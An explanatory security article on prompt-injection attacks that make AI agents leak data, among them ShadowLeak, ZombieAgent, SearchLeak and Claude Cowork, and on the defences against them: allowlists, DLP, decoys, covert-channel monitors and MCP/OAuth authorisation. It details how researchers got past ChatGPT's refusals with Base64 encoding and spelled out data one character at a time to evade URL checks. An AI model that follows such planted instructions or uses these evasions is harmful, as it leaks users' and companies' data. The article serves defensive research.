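EchoLeak's data left through the employee's browser, so the browser's domain list could have blocked it. ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, let data leave without passing through the browser.

*ShadowLeak*, from the security company Radware, describes a user who has connected a Gmail account to OpenAI's Deep Research and asks for a report on the day's emails. One of the emails contains hidden instructions, for example in white text on a white background. Deep Research follows them, finds an employee's name and address in another email, and sends both to the attacker by opening a web address that contains them. Its own browsing tool makes the request from OpenAI's servers, so the request never passes through the user's laptop or their employer's network.

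Radware's researchers needed several attempts. ChatGPT refused direct requests to send personal data, and when they disguised the request, it treated the attacker's address as suspicious. Naming the browsing tool and telling the agent to retry sometimes worked. The attack became reliable when they told the agent to encode the data in Base64 first, supposedly for security. According to Radware, this worked because the model encoded the data before calling the tool, so the software that handled the call received only a harmless-looking string. The final version succeeded in every test, though the researchers don't say how many they ran.

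In EchoLeak, the researchers had to find a relay among the permitted domains, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. A Radware spokesperson said the company had not seen attackers exploit the flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

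OpenAI's new rule allowed ChatGPT to open an address only as it had received it, with nothing added. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the researchers got around this by supplying a separate ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened these in the order that spelled out the stolen text, so the sequence of requests revealed the data even though each request obeyed the rule. The researchers reported this in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16.

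In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter check. An agent may open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler that cannot see users' conversations has already found that exact address in public. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted sites partly because a trusted site can redirect to another server. A similar check on image addresses in Copilot would probably have blocked EchoLeak, because an address containing newly stolen text would not already have been public.

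A patient attacker might still publish a page for each letter and wait for the crawler to find them. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This would make it harder to spell out a long text, though some data could still leak.

### The same weakness in 2026

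In June 2026, a year after the EchoLeak announcement, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used a permitted Microsoft service as a relay. The victim only has to click a link to Microsoft's own search page for Copilot, with instructions in the part of the address that normally holds a search query. Link filters tend to let the link through because it leads to a real Microsoft site. After the click, Copilot follows the instructions, searches the mailbox and puts an email's subject line into the address of an image. The subject line alone may be enough to do harm, since some services put login codes there.

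Microsoft's software converted the code for images in Copilot's answers to plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. That request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted domains. Bing's image search servers then sent a request to the attacker's address.

Bing was also on the list that Ravia published in 2025. Whatever Microsoft changed after EchoLeak, the list still included a service that would fetch an address chosen by an attacker. Varonis therefore advises checking whether each permitted domain can do this. Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak, listed as CVE-2026-42824, on its servers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5, while NVD scored it 7.5. It also reports that Varonis had demonstrated the attack but had not observed a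 real one.

A company's own tools had a better chance of detecting this attack than they did with ShadowLeak, because the instructions were in a link that the employee clicked. Varonis recommends looking for Copilot search links that contain image code or encoded instructions. A web gateway that decrypts traffic could do this if it had a rule for such links.

### Who could have seen the data leave

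The table compares what observers in different positions could have seen during EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. The entries follow from how the attacks worked. The Gmail entry is the least certain, because Radware didn't publish what Gmail's logs recorded.

| Vantage point | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (the user's laptop) | The browser's image request to Teams, with the stolen text in the address | The user's question and the finished report |
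| Company network | A connection to Microsoft; the full address only with decryption | A connection to ChatGPT, but not the request to the attacker |
| Cloud broker (CASB) | Use of Copilot; the image request only if the broker carried and decrypted it | Use of ChatGPT and perhaps its link to Gmail, but not the request to the attacker |
| Provider's servers | At Microsoft: the email, Copilot's answer and the relayed request | At OpenAI: the email, the tool call and the request to the attacker |
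| Tool server | Microsoft's mail and file services: Copilot reading with the employee's permissions | Gmail: ChatGPT reading with the user's permission |

In both cases, only the provider could see the whole attack. The company had some chance of noticing EchoLeak, since the stolen text passed through the employee's browser on its way to Teams. But the request looked like one Microsoft page loading an image from another Microsoft service.

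Many companies would not have seen the full address on their networks either, because Microsoft discourages them from decrypting this traffic. Microsoft strongly recommends that customers remove or bypass duplicate network processing for Microsoft 365, and in its guidance on network intermediation it treats decryption as a problem for administrators to detect. The advice is meant to protect performance, because an extra proxy can cause noticeable lag in Teams. A company that follows the advice can tell that a laptop contacted Microsoft but can't read what the laptop sent.

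Better software on the laptop would not have helped against ShadowLeak. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents Agent Detector, a tool that looks for processes that both contact a language model service and run commands. It combines this with configuration files and records of installed and previously run programs. In a small test, it detected all 12 synthetic agents in most runs without flagging ordinary programs that behaved similarly. But all of these signs come from an agent running on the computer. With Deep Research, the agent's loop and tools run at OpenAI, and the laptop runs only a browser or the ChatGPT app. The study excludes cloud agents because they leave no footprint on the laptop.

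Radware describes ShadowLeak as invisible to enterprise defences, which is accurate for the outgoing request. But the email first had to reach the user's mailbox, where a mail filter could have removed the hidden text. Radware recommends this filtering as a partial defence. It also recommends monitoring whether an agent's actions match the user's request, and it sells this kind of product.

The provider's logs show customers part of what the provider can see. Microsoft's documentation says Copilot's audit log lists the files and messages Copilot used, and whether Microsoft detected an injection in any of them. The log would presumably not flag an attack that got past the classifier, but an investigator could still see that Copilot had read a stranger's email and a confidential file for the same answer. The log doesn't contain the full prompt or response, according to TechInformed, so the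 investigator has to retrieve those with a separate Microsoft tool. OpenAI offers business customers a log of app usage, shared data and connected sources. Such records could help a company work out what data it had lost, but only after the attacker had taken it.

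## What network rules and data loss prevention still stop

When a company runs an agent on its own machines, the agent's outgoing requests cross the company's network, which was not the case in ShadowLeak. A network rule can then block connections to unknown servers, however the attacker persuaded the model to try. This is the best argument against broad claims like Tenable's that existing tools "won't detect or prevent AI security risks". In at least one experiment, a plain list of permitted domains prevented a common kind of theft every time.

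### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested network rules on an agent that ran entirely on local machines and used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. In every run, the user asked for a summary of a web page. Software fetched the page and copied its text into the context window, which also held a made-up API key. An instruction hidden in the page told the agent to verify its connection by sending a web request, with the key in the address, to a server that recorded whatever arrived.

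The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, and sent the agent to the page directly or through redirects. The instruction told the agent to send the key either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1 percent). In 95 percent of those cases the final answer looked harmless, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed about 400 leaks. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

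Lan and colleagues then tested several defences, each in 30 runs, against the simplest attack, which put the instruction in the page's body and had the key sent whole.

| Defence | How it works | Model tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened system prompt | Tells the model that web content is data, not commands | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters | Mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
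| Both of these | | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | Permits requests to four named domains only | 100% | 0% |
| Suspicious-address rule | Blocks bare IP addresses, some domain endings and words like "collect" | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | Blocks addresses containing words like "secret" or "token" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | Blocks values that look random | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the most convincing. The model tried to send the key in all 30 runs, and the software stopped it every time. Using a small model probably inflated the 88.1 percent figure, but it doesn't weaken this result, because the software only checks whether the domain is on the allowlist, however the model chose it.

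A better model can still choose the wrong domain. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave agents a secret that they were allowed to send only to one trusted address. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ignored all ten types of plainly worded attack, but when the attacker's page gave an address resembling the trusted one, it sent the secret there in 70 percent of runs. An allowlist requiring an exact match would have blocked all those requests.

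### Filters that the attack barely tested

The zeros for the two content filters are much weaker evidence. The model tried to send the key in only 7 of 30 runs with the keyword filter on, and in none with the entropy filter on, so the entropy filter had nothing to block. These low counts are odd, because the filters act after the model has written a request and shouldn't change how often it tries to send the key. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values when monitoring was on, but they describe no way for it to detect the monitoring.

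It might not have blocked the key anyway. Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each character's share of the string. The filter blocked values longer than 10 characters that scored above 4 bits per character. The paper's sample key is SECRET_API_KEY_12345. Of its 20 characters, 14 appear once, while E and the underscore appear three times each. Its entropy is 0.7 × 4.32 + 0.3 × 2.74, or about 3.85 bits per character, so the filter would let it through. Real keys are more random, and Lan and colleagues put their entropy at 4.5 to 5.5 bits.

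The other filters were tested on easier cases than they would face in practice. The sample key contains the word "secret", which the keyword filter looks for. The suspicious-address rule blocks the word "collect", and the paper's example requests go to a page with that name. An attacker who knew the rule could rename the page. The attacker's domain in these tests, evil-collector.net, also clearly didn't belong to the company.

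Splitting the key makes it harder to recognise. Sensitive data appeared in the first request in 96.7 percent of runs where the key was to be sent whole, but in only 26.3 percent of runs where it was to be sent in four pieces. Part of this drop came from failed attacks, since the agent sent something in 99 percent of whole-key runs but only 77 percent of split-key runs. About a third of the split-key attacks that sent anything were recognisable from the first request.

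These figures need some caution, because the paper gives a lower rate for the first three requests together (15.8 percent) than for the first request alone. That is impossible under the paper's own definition, since the first request is one of the three. The direction is still believable, because a four-character piece is too short for the entropy filter to examine and won't contain a word like "password".

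Unlike Lan and colleagues, Rahman and Kim adapted their attacks to the filter. Their first guard blocked any request that would send the exact text of the secret to an untrusted address. They then told GPT-4o to disguise the secret, for instance by reversing it or writing it in Base64. The secret leaked in 56.7 percent of attempts without the guard and 50.0 percent with it. A second guard undid these disguises before checking requests and stopped all of these attacks. It failed every time against ROT13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, because nobody had programmed it to undo that cipher.

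A more capable model could make such filters less effective, because it can encode data in more ways. When asked, GPT-4o wrote five of six encodings correctly and failed only at base32. Existing products also miss encoded data. *PerceptFence* (2026), a study of privacy filters for assistants that view a user's screen, tested Presidio, a general-purpose detector of personal data. Presidio found 17.6 percent of the sensitive items written in Base64 and 37.5 percent of those in ROT13.

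### Permitted destinations that pass data on

An allowlist filters traffic by destination, so encoding or splitting the data doesn't help the attacker. The attacker has to find a permitted destination that will pass the data on, as EchoLeak did with Microsoft Teams.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a user's computer, had the same problem in January 2026. By default it could send web traffic only to a short list of domains, including Anthropic's API. PromptArmor, a security company, hid instructions in a file that the user uploaded. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agent then used the attacker's API key to send the user's files to Anthropic's file storage, where they landed in the attacker's account. A rule that checks only the domain cannot distinguish one Anthropic customer from another. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could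 check whose key each request carries, but someone would have to write such a rule for every permitted service where anyone can store files.

Some agents also need to reach sites that nobody can list in advance. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of data theft through agents' tools, calls domain lists impractical for general-purpose retrieval and says users typically approve a whole tool, such as web search, without seeing the addresses it will open. Even detailed logs often truncate long addresses, which hides the data at the end. The agent in *Silent Egress* summarised web pages, and a real user might name any page on the internet. Lan and colleagues didn't measure how many legitimate requests their list of four domains would have blocked.

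For agents that need the open web, OpenAI checks the full URL instead, using its record of pages that are already public. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The check also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A user who sees their own address in the warning has a better chance of spotting a theft than one who sees only an unfamiliar link. But OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through. Embrace The Red concludes that the problem isn't solved, although attacks have become more complex.

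None of these checks on destinations affects the planted change to the hotel chain's bank details, which goes to the usual database.

### What Purview inspects in Copilot

Vendors have also extended DLP to AI assistants, and Microsoft documents its version in detail. The table combines Microsoft's general description of Purview's checks on Microsoft 365 Copilot with its notice about a newer control on outside email.

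| Material | What Purview checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Text the user types | Sensitive data types, such as card numbers | The contents of files uploaded with the prompt |
| Stored files | Sensitivity label | Files without a label |
| Emails | Sensitivity label | Emails sent before 2025; calendar invitations |
| Emails from outside (preview) | Sender's domain | What the email says |
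| Copilot's answer | No check listed | The wording of the answer |

If a user's prompt contains a card number, Purview can stop Copilot from answering, or let it answer but block it from searching the web. A file that Copilot is barred from using because of its label can still appear among the cited sources. Label checks originally covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* reports an extension of these checks to files stored anywhere, including on the user's computer.

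The check on typed text is useful against careless employees, but it would have done nothing against EchoLeak, whose instructions arrived in an email. A label rule could have limited the damage by keeping labelled files out of the context window.

The newest control, which prevents Copilot from using any email from outside the company, including email already in the mailbox, would probably have stopped EchoLeak altogether. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested it with a message from Google, which stayed in the inbox but became invisible to Copilot. The control is a conventional DLP rule based on where text came from, a cruder version of the provenance labels some researchers attach to data inside an agent.

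The control would also stop an account manager from asking Copilot what the hotel chain wants. Even companies in the same corporate group count as outsiders if they have separate Microsoft 365 accounts. If a colleague forwards the hotel chain's email, the sender's domain becomes internal, so the attacker's text would presumably get through. The control is off by default, and Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) puts its general release in June 2027, delayed from January.

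Microsoft provides a ready-made data loss prevention policy that looks for sensitive data in prompts, but it starts in simulation mode. Until the company changes that setting, the policy logs matches without blocking them.

The customer also depends on Microsoft to enforce the rules correctly. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot was using confidential emails in their Sent Items and Drafts folders despite a policy against it. Microsoft traced this to a code error and was rolling out a fix by February 10, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The author points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so this should have been easy to test. A company can check for such errors by planting a labelled email in each folder and regularly asking Copilot about it.

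The documentation is less clear about Copilot's own actions. In June 2026, a customer asked whether Purview could detect Copilot operating a computer to upload a file to an outside site such as Gmail. Pilladi Padma Sai Manisha (2026), a Microsoft moderator, could not confirm from the documentation that it could. Purview may catch such an upload through its software on the laptop, but a company would have to test this before relying on it.

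### Gateways and decoys

An AI gateway is a proxy between a company's applications and the models they use. It can log and filter prompts and responses. For an agent the company built itself, the gateway receives everything that goes into the context window, including retrieved emails and web pages, so it covers more than Purview's check on typed text. It cannot receive Copilot's full prompt, because Microsoft assembles that on its own servers.

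The attacks a gateway catches depend on its filters. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested filters on attacks designed to extract credentials. A filter on incoming text caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 15 percent of harmless prompts. A filter on the model's output caught 55 percent, with 8 percent false alarms.

Rahman and Kim got better results from a second language model that only checked whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or encode a secret. It flagged all 80 attack pages and no clean ones. But they had described this kind of attack in its prompt, and they call the result an upper bound. Tenable says its product detects and disables injections, but its article gives no test results.

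Decoy credentials take a different approach. The company puts fake keys in the agent's context window next to any real ones. No legitimate task uses a fake key, so if one turns up in the agent's output, something has gone wrong. Chauhan and Revankar give a simple formula for the chance of catching a thief who takes one key at random:

P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here k is the number of decoys, m is the number of real keys, and β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With four decoys, one real key and a 1 percent miss rate, P is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79 percent. The formula fails if the attacker can tell which key is real, for instance because nearby text mentions the tool that uses it. In their single-message tests, a decoy detector caught 30 percent of attacks with no false alarms. Decoy keys also give no warning when an attacker steals something else, such as the hotel chain's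 contract.

Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to documents in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*. They hide an identifier in a document's text, using invisible characters, look-alike letters or the choice of words. An AI service can then recognise the identifier in an uploaded document and refuse to process the document. The identifiers always survived ordinary handling such as copying and format conversion, and the most robust version survived deliberate attempts at removal 97 percent of the time. A company can't deploy this alone, because AI providers would have to check uploads for the identifiers.

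### Adding up small leaks

An attacker who leaks one character per message can stay below the threshold of any filter that judges each message separately. Chauhan and Revankar therefore built a monitor that adds up the leakage across a conversation. A trained model estimates how many bits of information each message reveals about the secret, and the monitor blocks the conversation when the total reaches a limit, which was 10 bits in the main test.

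A test of the monitor used 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, with four to eight small leaks in each. It caught 90 percent, typically around the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless conversations. A search for the exact secret caught none, and a language model that judged each turn separately caught 12 percent.

The monitor is weak against short attacks because its estimate for a single turn cannot exceed about 4.1 bits, so it needs at least three turns to reach the limit. An attacker can also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the company stores it between sessions. The most serious gap is that the prototype doesn't examine the arguments of tool calls. The agent in *Silent Egress* leaked its key through those arguments, so this monitor would have missed the attack even when the key went out in four pieces. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the same count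 to tool calls before the calls run.

### Data hidden in ordinary output

A message can also carry data that no reader would notice. Suppose an agent writes a customer record with ten fields to a system that the attacker can read. The fields can be arranged in 10! orders, about 3.6 million, without changing the record's meaning, so the choice of order can carry log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits, enough for a six-digit login code. The destination is permitted and the record contains nothing sensitive, so neither an allowlist nor a content filter would normally block it.

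Security researchers call this a covert channel. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes closing such channels by rewriting everything an agent sends. The software sorts fields into a fixed order, removes invisible characters, and replaces look-alike letters with standard ones. These changes are harmless in most business text, and a company can make them without deciding whether a message is suspicious. Later stages replace synonyms with a standard word or have a language model rephrase the whole message.

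To limit data that might still get through, the monitor gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills over time. Base64 text, for example, uses up to 6 bits of the allowance per character. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

Metere reports that the monitor removed all measurable hidden data from every channel it could destroy without ruining the message, except the average brightness of images, which could still carry a limited amount. Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the project. The test used the paper's own set of 15 hiding methods, so an attacker using a different method might do better. Metere also accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

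Few companies need this protection yet. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak put stolen text in a web address, and a model that can't write base32 would struggle to encode a password by rearranging ten fields. A malicious plug-in could do it easily, because it is ordinary software. A language model that rephrases every message may also change the meaning of a contract clause. The monitor removes the invisible characters and look-alike letters that Raz and colleagues use to mark documents, so a company that installed both defences might erase its own marks.

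## Why a valid credential does not make a tool call authorised

The planted change to the hotel chain's bank details goes to the company's own customer database, so the last conventional controls that could stop it are the database's login and permissions, and they allow it. A stricter login would not help, because the existing one already identifies the assistant correctly.

### Four questions about one tool call

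A tool call raises four questions for the system that receives it: who is calling (authentication), what that caller may do (permission), for whom the caller is acting (delegation) and whether that person wanted this action (intent). Suppose the assistant adds a note about the renewal to the hotel chain's record, as the account manager asked, and also replaces the bank account number in that record, as the attacker requested by email.

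| Question | How the database can answer it | Renewal note | New account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checks the credential | The assistant | The assistant |
| Permission | Looks up what the caller may do | May edit customer records | May edit customer records |
| Delegation | Reads the user's name from the credential | The account manager | The account manager |
| Intent | Has nothing to check | Wanted | Not wanted |

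The database gets the same answers about authentication, permission and delegation for both changes, so it accepts both.

Intent is also hard to define. The account manager asked for an update to the record without listing the fields, and might have wanted the new account number included if the hotel chain really had changed banks. The company's wishes also matter, since many finance departments wouldn't let an account manager approve such a change alone. An authorised call is therefore one that the user asked for and the company allows in the circumstances. The assistant received its credential before it read the email, so the credential can't show whether the call meets either condition.

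An assistant can also exceed its authority without an attacker. In January 2026, a coding error let Copilot use confidential emails against company policy. The employees were allowed to open those emails and Copilot was working for them, so it would have passed a check of identity and permissions. The case was fairly mild because Copilot was only reading, but a similar bug in an agent that can edit records could do more damage with equally valid credentials.

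### The confused deputy

The standard example of this problem long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, and staff had given it a licence to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

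Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had a licence for that directory, the operating system let it open the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

According to Hardy, the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when staff added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using for a given file. Extra checks didn't solve this, even though the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Banning writes to the directory would have blocked legitimate output, and banning writes to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed.

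The assistant is in the compiler's position. The account manager's permission to edit customer records corresponds to the licence, and the attacker's email corresponds to the file name that the user typed. Like the operating system, the database checks whether the assistant may make the change but not who suggested it.

Tymshare's first repair works less well for agents. Programmers added a command that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, so a request to open the billing file on the user's authority would fail. The compiler's programmers knew which authority each kind of output needed. A language model, however, receives the account manager's request and the attacker's email in the same context window. If it had to specify whose instruction it was following, a successful injection could make it identify the wrong source.

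Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security software vendor Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents.

A capability for the hotel chain's record alone would protect every other customer's record, but not the hotel chain's, which is the one the attacker wants to change. To stop that change, the capability would have to cover only the renewal fields, and something other than the model would have to choose those fields before the model read the email. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) relates protection from such attacks to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input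 must not influence protected data. Software that enforced this would check where the new account number came from as well as which record the assistant may edit.

### How an agent gets a token

Most agents get their credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives an access token, a string it attaches to its requests. Each token has scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read".

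MCP uses OAuth for connections over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the specification of July 28, 2026, sets out the process. If the customer database has an MCP server, which is the software that offers the database's functions to agents as tools, it works like this:

1. The assistant's MCP client, the software that connects it to tools, sends the server a request without a token. The server refuses, and tells the client how to find the authorisation server that issues its tokens. It can also name the scopes that the request needs.
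2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the account manager's browser. Its request names the MCP server it wants to reach and the scopes it wants.
3. The account manager logs in and agrees. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
4. The client checks, where it can, that the code came from the authorisation server it expected. It then exchanges the code for a token. It must also supply a secret that it created earlier, so that a thief who copies the code can't use it.
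5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for that server.

The account manager takes part in this process once, and the model can then make any number of calls until the token expires. A scope that allows edits to customer records lets the model change both the renewal note and the bank account number.

Narrower scopes would help, but clients often don't know which ones they need. If a server doesn't name the scopes for a request, the client should ask for every scope the server publishes. The Model Context Protocol security guidance therefore warns developers not to publish every possible scope, and recommends starting with low-risk scopes and adding more when a call requires them.

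A server may decide which scopes a call needs by looking at the call's arguments. The database's developers could use this to require a separate scope for changing bank details. The planted change would then send the account manager back to the authorisation page, where they might notice the problem. But the Model Context Protocol also recommends that clients keep their existing scopes when they request new ones. After one legitimate change of bank details, the assistant could have a token that allows the next planted change without asking the account manager to authorise it.

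### Why a server may not forward a token

An MCP server often needs to call another service to complete a request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* forbids the server from passing on the token it received from the client. Instead, it must use a separate token from the other service's authorisation server. The MCP server must also reject any token it receives that was meant for another service.

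The Model Context Protocol guidance gives several reasons not to forward a token from one service to another. If both services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the other. The second service may also record the wrong caller in its logs, and forwarding can bypass controls, such as rate limits, that depend on knowing which service the token was for.

The July 2026 revision also tightens the connection between clients and authorisation servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must check the issuer's name whenever an authorisation response includes one, and must not reuse its credentials with a different authorisation server. This is meant to stop a malicious authorisation server from tricking the client into sending it a code issued by an honest server. The protection still has a gap because honest servers are only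 encouraged to include their names, but the maintainers expect to require this in a later revision.

These rules are worth having because tokens get stolen, but they do little against a hijacked agent, which legitimately holds a token for each of its servers. The agent can read the attacker's email with its mail token and edit the hotel chain's record with its database token, while sending each token only to the server it is meant for.

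### When the token goes to the wrong party

Developers often leave token handling to another company, whose service, called a token manager, stores the token. The agent stores only a reference to a "connection", which links one user, one agent and one tool. *Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, examined such services and found 16 vulnerable instances. In each type of attack, the service loses track of which user, agent or tool an authorisation belongs to.

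| Attack | What goes wrong | Instances | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session fixation | An attacker starts linking an account and sends the link to a victim, who finishes the process and so connects their own account to the attacker's session | 5 | Check that the same person starts and finishes |
| Open redirect | The victim's browser delivers the login code to an address the attacker chose | 2 | Accept only exact matches for the return address |
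| Client ID confusion | Several agents share one identifier, so a user who agrees to one of them also lets in a malicious one | 3 | Give each agent its own identifier |
| Cross-agent account takeover | A malicious agent receives a login code meant for another agent | 6 | Give every tool of every agent its own return address |

In one demonstration, the victim's company had built an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents, and only people from that company could log in to it. The attacker built a separate Copilot Studio agent with a malicious login address and sent the victim a link. When the victim clicked the link once, the attacker received a login code for the company's agent. The attacker could then log in to that agent as the victim and use any data and tools the victim could use there.

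Microsoft fixed this flaw, but some other vendors hadn't fixed theirs by the time of the talk. The MCP specification uses the term "confused deputy" for a similar problem, in which an MCP server identifies itself to an outside service with the same ID for all its clients. A user's consent for an honest client can then also let a malicious client in, so the server must ask for consent for each client separately.

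Luo and colleagues drew their remedies largely from established OAuth practice. They are good remedies because they rely on exact checks, such as whether a return address matches, and not on a model's judgement. But they only ensure that a token belongs to the right user, agent and tool, and all three are correct during the planted change to the hotel chain's record.

### Letting the company decide

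With ordinary OAuth, each employee decides which MCP servers to connect. A company may not know what its staff have approved, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to MCP that became stable in June 2026, moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension, the account manager logs in to the assistant with their work account. The client then requests a grant from the identity provider to use a particular MCP server, and the provider checks the company's rules, such as which groups may use the customer database. If the provider approves, the client exchanges the grant for an access token at the database's authorisation server. The account manager doesn't see a separate consent page for each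 server.

The grant identifies the user and the application separately. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes it as a statement that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server". This is better than letting the assistant log in as the account manager, because a log that records both names can help an investigator tell the assistant's edits from the account manager's. But the client is an application, and if it runs several agents for the same person, the grant doesn't necessarily show which agent made a call.

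Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. The Model Context Protocol announcement also lists Anthropic's Claude products and servers from Asana, Atlassian, Figma and others. The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorisation server all support it, and it is never on by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can't be used with servers that require no login.

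Such servers comply with the specification, because authorisation is optional in MCP, as it was in the previous version (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Programs on the user's computer that connect directly to the client don't use this OAuth process, and get their credentials from the computer's settings.

The specification and its extension cover access to a server in much more detail than individual calls:

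| Decision | What MCP provides | What implementers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a server requires a login | A standard process for web connections | Whether to use it |
| Where a token works | Binding rules if the server uses authorisation | How to store tokens safely |
| What a token permits | Scopes, with advice to keep them few | What each scope covers |
| Which employees can reach a server | Central control through the extension | Whether to adopt it, and the company's rules |
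| Whether a particular call should run | Ways to request another scope or a confirmation | When to use them, and any other check |

The July release makes checks on individual calls easier to build. Web requests must now carry the tool's name in a header, a short field outside the main message, so a gateway can allow or block a tool without reading the whole request. The calls for the renewal note and the new account number would carry the same tool name, but developers can also copy chosen arguments into headers, which a policy engine could use to treat the two calls differently.

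A server can also pause a call to request more information. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement quotes Supabase, a database company that plans to ask users to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data. This comes closest to checking intent. The server receives only an answer, so it has to rely on the client to put the question to a person.

### Approving a tool and approving a request

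Many clients have their own approval step, separate from OAuth. An approval may cover one call or every future call to a tool. If the account manager permanently approves the tool that edits customer records, the planted change needs no further approval. If they approve each call and the dialog shows the old and new account numbers, they have a chance of catching it. If the dialog only mentions a record update, they have little information to judge it by.

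Asking the user about every call soon becomes tiresome, so clients need a way to pick out the risky ones. MCP lets servers annotate a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume the riskiest case, although clients vary in how strictly they do this.

These annotations are only hints. A server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations points out. Clients must therefore distrust annotations from untrusted servers. In practice, most clients trust a server simply because someone installed it, and none showed annotations in their approval prompts when the post appeared in March 2026.

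A malicious tool definition can do harm before anyone calls the tool. The definition includes a description of what the tool does, which the client normally puts into the model's context window. An attacker who offers a currency converter could add an instruction to look up customers' bank details before every conversion and include them in the request. The user thinks they are approving a currency converter, but the model reads the hidden instruction as part of the tool's documentation. OAuth doesn't prevent this, because the converter can have a valid token for its own service.

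The server can also change its tool definitions later. MCP allows this, and clients can subscribe to notices that a server's list of tools has changed. A client could save each approved definition and ask for approval again if the wording changed. That would catch a harmless tool that later became malicious, but not one that was malicious from the start.

A server that runs on the employee's laptop is riskier still, because it is ordinary software and can act without the model. The Model Context Protocol guidance requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the user the full command and get approval before running it. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox, an environment that limits its access to files and the network. This is familiar advice for untrusted programs, and conventional endpoint tools can help.

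Tools that are accurately described can still be dangerous in combination. Researchers have shown an attack in which a calendar event contained hidden instructions and the agent also had a tool for running code. An accurate annotation on the calendar tool wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the danger depended on the code-running tool. In March 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) were considering five proposals for richer annotations, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Such annotations could help a client detect a dangerous combination, but MCP guidance is that developers should use sandboxes or network controls for anything they need to guarantee.

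### Whether better credentials are enough

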